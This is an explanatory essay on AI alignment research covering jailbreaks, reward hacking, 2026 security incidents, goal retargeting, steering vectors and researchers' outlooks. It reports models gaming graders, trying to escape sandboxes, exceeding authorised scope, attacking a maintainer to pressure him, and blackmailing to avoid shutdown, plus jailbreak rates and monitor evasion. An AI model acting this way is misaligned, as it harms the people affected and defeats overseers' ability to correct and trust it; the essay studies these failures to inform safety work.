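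The post's author accepted much of this but answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. In the commenter's terms, alignment by default predicts, first, that it should be easy to train an aligned persona and, second, that it should be easy to make that persona dominant even when users try to displace it. The author thinks jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first, and the commenter agreed about the second. This seems fair, and it fits emergent misalignment, where a little training was enough to bring out another persona.

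The commenter's other reply was that some jailbreaks deceive the assistant by describing false circumstances in which helping would be right. An assistant that believes the story is gullible, but its decision may be morally reasonable given the facts as it understands them. The commenter argued that this kind of deception can only work on a model that has absorbed a human moral system to some extent. A critic doubted that most jailbreaks depend on a false belief, and noted that models seem to recognize that a request is harmful even while they comply. Someone could count how many jailbreaks in existing collections of real examples involve deception, but nobody in the discussion had done so.

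Jailbreaks also come from people who search hard for exceptions. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Someone who makes 3,000 of them still succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

so frequent news of jailbreaks is compatible with a rule that nearly always holds. Another commenter made a related point about security. A password is an input that defeats a computer's defences, but this does no harm as long as finding it is too expensive. Jailbreaks have so far been cheap, which is why they remain a real problem.

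The calculation is less comforting for a capable agent. If its rules have rare exceptions, an agent that searches through thousands of plans may find some that fall under those exceptions, even without a malicious user.

### The task or the score

Much recent reinforcement learning uses automatic grading. Developers build *environments*, each with a task, some tools and a program that scores the result. If the scoring program has a flaw, a model that aims for a high score can outscore one that aims to do the task. The same is true when human raters make predictable mistakes.

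Current models exploit such flaws. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of reward hacking in *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. These include the cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

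Flawed graders seem to be common. Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it was using, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In February 2026 the company had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month while it reviewed them.

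Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 real training environments that allowed or had produced reward hacking, to see how they would affect the model. In simulations, this model tried to break out of the isolated systems it ran in, attack other infrastructure and alter its own reward function. ITmedia reports that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

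However, the misconduct was much less general than in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model was no worse than an ordinary Claude on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

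Astral Codex Ten calls this potentially great news because, if the result generalises, automatic grading does harm only in tasks that look graded. It offers the cybersecurity class as a possible explanation, since a model may learn to hack a grader to pass its training without taking on a malicious character.

But this deliberately misaligned model looked largely normal on broad safety evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A developer who didn't know about its training could have passed it as safe. It is also odd, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, that the skills a model learns from graded tasks carry over to ordinary work while the bad habits do not.

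In everyday work with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist saw overconfidence and an irritating prose style, but none of the elaborate cheating that people report from benchmarks. He suggests that this is because some behaviors are reflexes, which need no reasoning, while others are plans that a model works out step by step. A sensational style is a reflex, and it persists even when users say they dislike it. A model has no reason to follow a plan for hacking benchmarks where it wouldn't help. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguished between kinds of grader. A model can hack an automatic grader, but it can only flatter or mislead one that applies looser standards, and he thinks models correctly treat people as the second kind.

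Both ideas are plausible, though Nostalgebraist's evidence is one person's experience. Neither implies that users are safe, since a model could also plan misconduct in a task without a grader if misconduct would help it succeed. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The company also ran simulations with models from six developers. Because these were designed to provoke misconduct, they can show what models are capable of but not how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

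### Incidents in 2026

The distinction between the task and the score became a practical concern in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. In all four cases, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks because the evaluators wanted to measure their full abilities.

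In its first analysis, Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their original assumptions and were reckless about actions that could do real harm. Anthropic also blamed the way people had set up the evaluations. In some cases the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and a fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model that trusted its instructions therefore had some reason to think that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that reward hacking in training caused these incidents, so the experiment with 80 environments shows only a possible cause.

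OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests they were pursuing the score, especially as they did real harm in the process. But an agent that wanted to do the task might also want to know what counted as success, so we can't tell from their interest in the scorer whether they ultimately wanted to get a high score or to do the task.

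In September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing revealed the problem in time for OpenAI to hold the model back. The model could have exceeded its scope because it was pursuing a high score or because it was too strongly driven to finish the task. Either way, it gave too little weight to limits it had presumably understood.

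Tests do not always give such a warning. Anthropic wrote of its own incidents that auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. The new tests should catch repetitions, but the company says the most worrying behaviours are still hard to identify before release.

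Penalising detected cheating can also make undetected cheating more common. If an automatic monitor catches 95 of every 100 kinds of cheating, the other five still earn a reward, so training reinforces them. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a method that doesn't rely on penalties. When a monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented even some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

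### Where training worked

Carlsmith wants people to count models' good behaviour as evidence. With fairly basic methods, developers have given models a tendency to behave well that carries over, imperfectly, to situations somewhat unlike the training examples. He thinks the outlook is considerably better if alignment stays about this easy until AI can do much of the work of alignment research.

Carlsmith also notes that models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task, being helpful or acting out a familiar character. He hasn't seen a convincing case of a model going rogue for some strange long-term goal of its own. This counts against the most alien picture of AI motives, but it is less comforting about safety in general, since an agent can do a lot of damage while trying to complete a task. He still finds some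 models' written reasoning creepy and suspects that their motives would look quite strange if fully understood.

A better choice of training seems to have helped with one known failure. In a 2025 simulation of a company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the scenarios in which it faced being shut down. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Demonstrations of good behaviour weren't enough to fix the problem, and teaching the model why blackmail is wrong worked best. Anthropic says newer models no longer do it.

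That fits what happened when cheating was permitted, since a demonstration of good behaviour is compatible with many reasons for it, and an explanation rules some of them out. However, the claim of a complete fix comes from the company itself, and a model may recognise a well-known test scenario from its training data.

In the broadest attempt to fix alignment failures, AI agents did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time. The ten failures, listed in Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), include sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and reward hacking. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and used the scores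 to plan its next attempt. A separate agent checked each proposal to stop it from using the test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 60 to 88 out of 100 would have closed 28 of the 40 points in its gap, or 70%. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, without noticeably reducing the abilities the researchers measured. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

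The agents did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six people. But the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it worked, while the agents could make more than 150 attempts. This makes the result a poor comparison of research ability, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as a direct one.

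In a more demanding test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, about 1/15,000 of the amount Anthropic usually uses. As with OpenAI's 120 examples of secure code, so little data could hardly have taught the model what honesty or flattery is. Training seems to have made the model act on concepts it already had, as the hopeful reading of emergent misalignment predicts.

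The result concerns failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, which Chen and colleagues call "well-characterized". Anthropic adds that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That omission is important because reward hacking arises in such training. The researchers also found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, so the automated researchers had some of the faults they were supposed to fix.

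### Overseers who can't check the answers

In all of these experiments, people could tell good behaviour from bad. Betley and colleagues could see that a model was giving malicious advice, and Chen and colleagues had benchmarks with known answers. People would lose this advantage with a system much more capable than they are. Such a system might write a program or propose a policy that its overseers can't evaluate, and mistakenly approving it would raise the training score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem, which they regard as harder and more dangerous to automate.

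An Anthropic experiment tried to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than they are by having a small model, the teacher, supervise the training of a larger one, the student. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to make up for the teacher's mistakes. On a scale where 0 means the student does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was not statistically significant.

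Even the successful version used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both far less capable than the people running the experiment. The researchers could calculate the score because they knew the right answers. Nobody has yet run the experiment with a student whose answers no human can check, and it is unclear how anyone would score it.

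## Setting a goal by editing the model instead of training it

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and a model already contains the concept its builders care about, they might be able to set its goal without relying on training. They would find the concept and connect it directly to whatever drives the model's choices. In principle this would work even on an AI that behaves well only as a strategy, because the edit replaces its goal however it behaved in training.

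### Retargeting the search

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth had noticed that people would propose elaborate training schemes and then add that good interpretability tools would make the schemes work much better. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argued that people with such tools could skip the schemes and set an AI's goal directly, which he called *retargeting the search*.

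The proposal needs two things to exist inside the AI. One is a concept that would make a good target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends, and natural abstraction is the reason for expecting to find one. The other is a *general-purpose search*, a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. A satnav is a simple example. It finds a route to any address, and typing in a new address changes the route without changing the map or the method. With G for the goal and M for the AI's model of the world,

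plan = Search(G, M)

The builders would first identify the concept they want, then find the search and the place from which it reads G. They would overwrite that place so that it refers to the chosen concept. The world-model and the search would not change, so the AI should be about as capable as before, but its plans should now serve the new goal.

Wentworth expects trained systems to develop a search like this because solving a problem usually involves solving smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any destination can handle both. One reusable procedure also takes up less of a network than many specialised ones.

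Wentworth claimed that retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since builders would no longer depend on training to produce the right goal. That is true only if the search controls everything important that the AI does. Outer alignment remains a problem because someone still has to choose the target. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that builders would have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search was only partly formed. Otherwise, the AI might become misaligned before they had changed anything.

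### Whether a mind has a place for its goal

A commenter on the 2022 post thought that the AIs we care about probably won't work like this, because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the intelligence would then lie in how it came up with those plans, so changing the standard it uses to choose among them might achieve very little.

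Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't check complete plans one at a time. To solve a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide where to look first. This shortcut works for any exit, so it would still work if the goal changed.

Other shortcuts would not carry over to a new goal. A chess program can use the same evaluation to play for either side, but switching sides only reverses its goal. Another commenter imagined giving a chess program the goal of having as many pawns as possible. Its evaluation of which positions win and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for this. A retargeted AI might therefore be much worse at its new goal than rival AIs are at the goals they were trained for. Someone else replied that this matters only if competition is fierce, and that an AI pursuing human values inefficiently might still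 do well enough.

An AI that sets itself subgoals runs many searches, which raises the question of which one to retarget. Wentworth answered that only the outermost search needs a new goal, and the AI can go on setting its own subgoals beneath it. The first commenter accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected search to play a minor part.

Retargeting was still Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, when he published *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research. One reader doubted that a mind has an "ultimate goal slot" and imagined editing a human who will spend fifty years alone on a well-stocked island, to make them work on one hard problem in number theory. With enough neuroscience, an edit might produce ten minutes of work, much as people pick up a puzzle for no deep reason. But over the years, the person will wonder why they are doing this. Editors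 can't easily remove that question, because solving a hard problem requires someone who keeps asking what is worth thinking about.

Another reader pointed out that people can plan for goals they don't have. A chess coach can work out the best way to beat her own pupil, and the plan will be about as good as one she would make to help him. The ability to plan therefore seems separate from the planner's goals, at least for short periods. An edit that kept a mind planning for a goal it didn't have would redirect much of its ability toward that goal.

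After several hours' thought, the doubter became somewhat more optimistic about editing a mind to work on a well-defined research problem, though perhaps nine tenths of its effort would be lost. Giving an AI human values still looked much harder to the doubter, because the edit would have to last however much the AI developed, and the AI might try to undo it. The disagreement seems to be mainly about how long a new goal would last, and thought experiments about people can't settle that for AI.

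### What researchers have found inside networks

The clearest example of a learned search is in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them. The network learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plans on internal grids with one number for each square of the board. A high number on a "down" grid, for example, means the network plans to push a box down from that square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

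When the researchers erased the information stored in the 59 grids that hold plans, the network's puzzle-solving rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could also change the network's move 86.3% of the time by editing the grids for box movements.

Part of this network's goal isn't stored anywhere an editor could overwrite it. Each step slightly reduced the reward in training, so the network learned to take short routes, but its plans contain no measure of length. It chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. To change this, an editor has to interfere with the search itself. The search is also far from general-purpose, because it can only get boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

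A network can be easy to redirect without storing its goals in one place. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that looked for cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and they could steer the network by changing one activation. But the network pursued different goals depending on the context, and its representations of them were redundant and spread out. Someone who edited one copy of a goal might therefore leave others in place.

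Language models plan ahead, but usually not far. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for internal representations of a later word that also shape the words before it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. In the Qwen-3 family (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), the ability to plan this way increased with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

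Good output doesn't prove that a model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task where earlier researchers had found Claude planning backwards from the rhyme. Even when researchers can decode information about future text from a model's activations, the model may not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that can be decoded in this way from information that shapes the output. Overwriting information that the model doesn't use won't change what it writes.

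*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found the closest thing to a goal slot in a language model by examining models during multi-step coding tasks. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carry a representation of the next step before the model begins it. This representation can trigger the same step in a different programming language, and a small additional tool can translate it into English. It is therefore readable and transferable, as retargeting requires. However, it represents a sub-goal, which in Wentworth's terms is what an inner search is working on. The outermost goal might have no comparable representation.

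*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model navigating a grid had a rough internal map that included its own position and the goal's. But the paper acknowledges that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. A square's location on a grid is also much simpler than a goal such as acting as the user intends.

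### Finding "what the user intends"

Wentworth thought builders would probably have to write the target in the AI's internal "concept-language" rather than find a ready-made concept of it. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values", but said that only experiments could show which targets are easy.

Spelling out a target requires more than a list of the right concepts. Suppose researchers have found one direction in a model's activations for "user", u, and another for "wants", w. The obvious way to combine them is to add them, but

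u + w = w + u

so the sum can't distinguish what the user wants from wanting the user. The model must have some way of recording which concept plays which role, and the builders would have to write in the same format. Wentworth and Lorell list a closely related question as unsolved, namely how a mind should represent the information in a natural latent.

Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect tool for this, since two runs on the same model can give quite different lists of features. A reader of *The Plan* raised the more basic objection that concepts such as love and humour are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, so builders would need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The reader doubted that an AI would learn such a concept without being taught it, or that anyone could make it the target of a search afterwards.

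Builders can already give a language model a goal in plain English, which the model translates into its own internal terms. This is a kind of retargeting, and it works well in everyday use. But it relies on training to make the model follow the instruction, and Wentworth was trying to avoid relying on training.

### Steering vectors

Current methods of editing can't install a goal, but they can change a model's character. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some trait. To compute one, researchers collect examples in which the model shows the trait and contrasting examples in which it doesn't, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

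v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

They then add a multiple of v to the activations h while the model is running:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The model's parameters stay the same, so the change lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which apply this method to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can obtain a persona vector automatically from only a plain-language description of the trait. They can use persona vectors to detect that fine-tuning has shifted a model's character, and then counteract the shift with a negative α. Chen and colleagues also proposed steering during training to prevent the shift, so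 the method can supplement training as well as replace it.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the helpful assistant persona as a whole. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The result, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

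The axis is nearly the same as the main direction in which the roles differ. The roles' positions along that main direction are also similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. This is some evidence that models share concepts of character, although all three learned from human text. The axis also affects models that have had only pretraining. Steering two of them towards the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. Assistant training therefore seems to build on a type of character that models have already learned in pretraining.

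Jailbreaks that told the three models to play a character who would comply succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, whereas the same harmful questions without the role got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. To counter them, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which intervenes only when a model drifts too far from the assistant. With v scaled to length 1 and τ as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

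h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without an overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a 60% reduction from the original rates would still leave about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

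Capping also helped in simulated conversations that went wrong without a jailbreak. Models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code, but drifted from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed the models about their consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

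Steering the models further from the assistant persona made them invent names and life stories. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant persona slightly increased refusals in some models.

The axis also doesn't measure goodness. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it went on to answer harmful questions. Lu and colleagues assume that one straight direction can represent the assistant, though they think this assumption is probably flawed. They also didn't test the most capable models or any that reason before answering. Their method makes a model more consistently like its usual self, which is useful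 only if developers have already given it a good character.

### How to know that it is the right concept

All of these methods rely on people, or AI systems standing in for them, to recognise the right concept. They choose the contrasting examples, name the direction, and decide whether the edited model behaves better. Human judgement was the weak point of training on ratings, so the main objection to editing is that it has the same weakness.

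The formula for a steering vector shows how this could happen. Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, h = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. The difference between the two averages is then

v = Σⱼ (average fⱼ with the trait − average fⱼ without it) · dⱼ

Every feature that differs between the two sets of examples becomes part of v, intended or not. If users approve whenever the AI does what they intended, a vector for "what the user intends" will contain "what the user approves of" just as much.

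This kind of contamination occurs in practice. Earlier researchers studied the Sokoban network with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict its moves from its activations. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also picked up channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. Edits based on a probe for the player's own moves succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that hold those moves.

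A defender of editing can reply that mistaken judgements do less harm here than in training. Suppose people put 2% of the examples in each set by mistake, because they wrongly approved or disapproved. If each feature is either fully on or off, the vector becomes

v = 0.96 d_intended + 1.00 d_approved

and more examples with the same error rate won't change those proportions. In training, by contrast, every additional mistake gives the model another reason to learn how its raters judge. This advantage shrinks if developers try many edits and keep the ones that look best.

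Researchers can also choose examples that separate the two features, such as users who approve because they got what they wanted and users who approve because someone fooled them. Approval is the same in both sets, so comparing them cancels it out and leaves the intended concept. The researchers need to know which users were fooled, which they can do by arranging the deception themselves. This works only for deceptions that people can recognise, and it doesn't address Gao's worry that the remaining concept is what better-informed people would judge to be true, rather than what is true.

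Wentworth hopes that theory can reduce reliance on human judgement. Mediation and redundancy are mathematical conditions, so researchers could test whether a variable inside an AI meets them without asking anyone whether the variable looks right. But the theory applies only if the intended concept is a natural latent. People would also still have to choose observables that pick out "what the user intends" rather than some other natural concept.

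Interpretability tools that aren't good enough for retargeting may still be useful. The commenter who objected that search takes a lot of computation also favoured schemes that can work with weaker tools, such as a debate in which one AI could point out that the other's activations suggest it is thinking about making a pathogen. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's position on the Assistant Axis while it is in use. A monitor can be valuable even if it misses some cases, but an AI retargeted to the wrong concept would pursue that concept in everything it plans.

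## How the two questions divide optimists and pessimists

Editing an AI's goal would be unnecessary if ordinary training could set it reliably, and there is nothing for either method to target if the AI lacks the right concepts. People's views on concepts and targeting therefore strongly influence which research they favour. The table shows the four combinations of views, the researchers closest to each, and the research that would make sense under each.

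| | Training can target the concepts that matter | Training can't reliably target them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will share those concepts | Pope (2023), Belrose (2024): improve feedback, training data and testing | Wentworth (2024, 2025): develop interpretability and a theory of concepts, then set goals directly |
| AI won't share them | Almost nobody: look for a goal simple enough to survive translation into an alien ontology | Yudkowsky (2022, 2024), Soares (2022, 2025): halt development |

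### The positions in the table

Pope is the most optimistic of these researchers. In an October 2023 debate with Liron Shapira, recorded as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, he said, "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved." When Shapira pointed out that OpenAI wouldn't go that far, Pope replied that the company wasn't giving the evidence enough weight. The debate took place before the experiments on emergent misalignment and the incidents of 2026, so he may have changed his mind since. Belrose, who wrote the 2024 reply to counting arguments with Pope, fits the same cell more loosely. If talk of an AI's goal only summarises its behaviour, targeting means getting the behaviour right in the situations the AI will meet. Either way, the remaining work is mostly improving what developers already do.

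Wentworth expects AI to share most human concepts but doesn't trust training to aim an AI's goals at them. At the end of 2025, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still described natural abstraction as the problem that blocks most otherwise promising plans. He sees two ways to make progress. Researchers can start from physical systems and ask which of their properties make certain summaries the right ones for any observer. For example, chaotic collisions make energy the right summary of a gas. Natural latents came out of this work. Researchers can also start from minds, by training networks of various designs on data from the physical world and looking for general laws about how the structure of the data ends up inside the networks. Wentworth considers this second approach largely unexplored.

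If there is little time left, he would hand some of the work to AI. But he expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck, because someone has to distinguish real progress from plausible rubbish. One reader thought he was repeating an old mistake by jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both that AI will share the concepts that matter and that training could target them, though Yudkowsky's doubts about shared concepts mainly concern reflective ones. Soares argued in 2022 that AI development will reach a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly start to generalise very widely. He expects the system's alignment to generalise much less well, and many of its earlier safety properties to break. If he is right, better feedback improves only the systems that come before the turn. No finished theory exists to replace feedback, so Yudkowsky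 and Soares want an international halt to development. Someone would still have to solve the technical problem before the halt ended.

Few people doubt natural abstraction but expect training to give an AI the intended goals, because alien concepts would also make targeting harder. In a note to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth explained that if natural abstraction fails, he expects that a human concept could still be translated faithfully into the AI's internal language, but that the translation would be very long. Builders would then need very high precision to install the concept. For instance, a concept that takes 20,000 bits to specify needs at least 20,000 perfect yes-or-no labels. Wentworth also expects that in that case AIs' ontologies would become more alien as the AIs become more powerful, so a translation that once worked might stop working.

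### Researchers who fit the table badly

Several people who work on alignment at the leading companies think that training targets the right concepts fairly well today but might stop doing so as systems become more capable. The table has no place for an answer that changes with the system's ability.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic. He bases this mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models of September 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and its November model was better still. Earlier in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write a memo about deception and cheating in the new reasoning models, which he says "didn't age well" because simple interventions turned out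 to work. He adds that it would be just as easy to train an evil version of Claude, which suggests that training can target quite different characters.

But Leike calls alignment unsolved for systems whose actions people can no longer understand. He wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take on that problem. He thinks researchers can supervise such an AI because it would be working in their own field.

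A reader of his post objected that human science corrects its errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas many copies of one model would share the same blind spots. The reader also argued that people could not check the risky judgements separately, because a model makes them throughout its work, for example when it decides which results to plot. Leike's evidence was later weakened when Anthropic admitted, after its security incidents, that audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. The audits still show an improvement in what they measure, but they evidently missed something important.

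Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, is more worried than Leike even though he thinks well of current models. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, compares Claude 3 Opus with an average person. If he had to choose between what each of them would want after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call and would probably pick Claude. At the beginning of 2024, he had given three reasons why inner alignment might be hard, with a probability that each would prove catastrophic:

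- Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model (5 to 10%). He has since lowered this to between 1 and 5%, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors rather than agents.
- Reinforcement learning might select a misaligned persona by accident (10 to 15%). This has happened, but so far only with personas that people could easily recognise as misaligned.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own (20 to 25%). Developers have done little training of this kind, so he thinks this danger is still almost untested.

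The last of these worries him most. Running a business rewards a model for acquiring resources and influence, and an agent with long-term goals has a reason to scheme. Once it schemes, rewards for good results no longer shape its goals, which can then drift anywhere.

In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

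His research priorities don't follow the table's divisions either. Like Wentworth, he wants better interpretability, but mainly to check what training has done. A more capable model can get better at behaving well during tests, but it is less clear that it can also get better at doing so without thinking about what it's doing. He also recommends *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known fault to test whether their methods detect and repair it.

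OpenAI's chief scientist combines the optimists' methods with a milder version of the pessimists' policy. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He considers generalisation the fundamental difficulty. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Drawing out a good character from pretraining is also fragile, because later training on very hard tasks may teach the model to bend its decent-sounding reasoning to get the result.

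People can also support slowing down or coordinating without believing that alignment is hopeless. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his estimate that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

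### How exact the target must be

Researchers also disagree about how closely an AI's goal has to match the intended one. An engineer who says training "works" may mean that a model nearly always does what people want, while a pessimist may use the word to mean that its goal is exactly right. Carlsmith argued in his November 2025 essay on human-like motivations that this difference explains much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares.

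He accepts, for the sake of argument, their claim that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals without limit would leave a world with almost nothing that people value. Like them, he expects current methods to produce motives that are at least somewhat alien. But he wants an AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. This is close to corrigibility, and it doesn't require the AI to want the same future as we do. He doesn't think anyone should be building an AI that people could safely leave to run the universe.

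Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. An AI that wanted to minimise the number of lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. An AI with a rule against lying wouldn't, because it considers only whether its next statement is a lie. Following instructions should work the same way. An AI that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, but an AI that follows only the present instruction would let people turn it off.

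The difference can be written as two ways of choosing an action a:

goal without limit: choose the a that maximises V̂(a)

rule: choose the most useful a among those for which R̂(a) = "not rogue"

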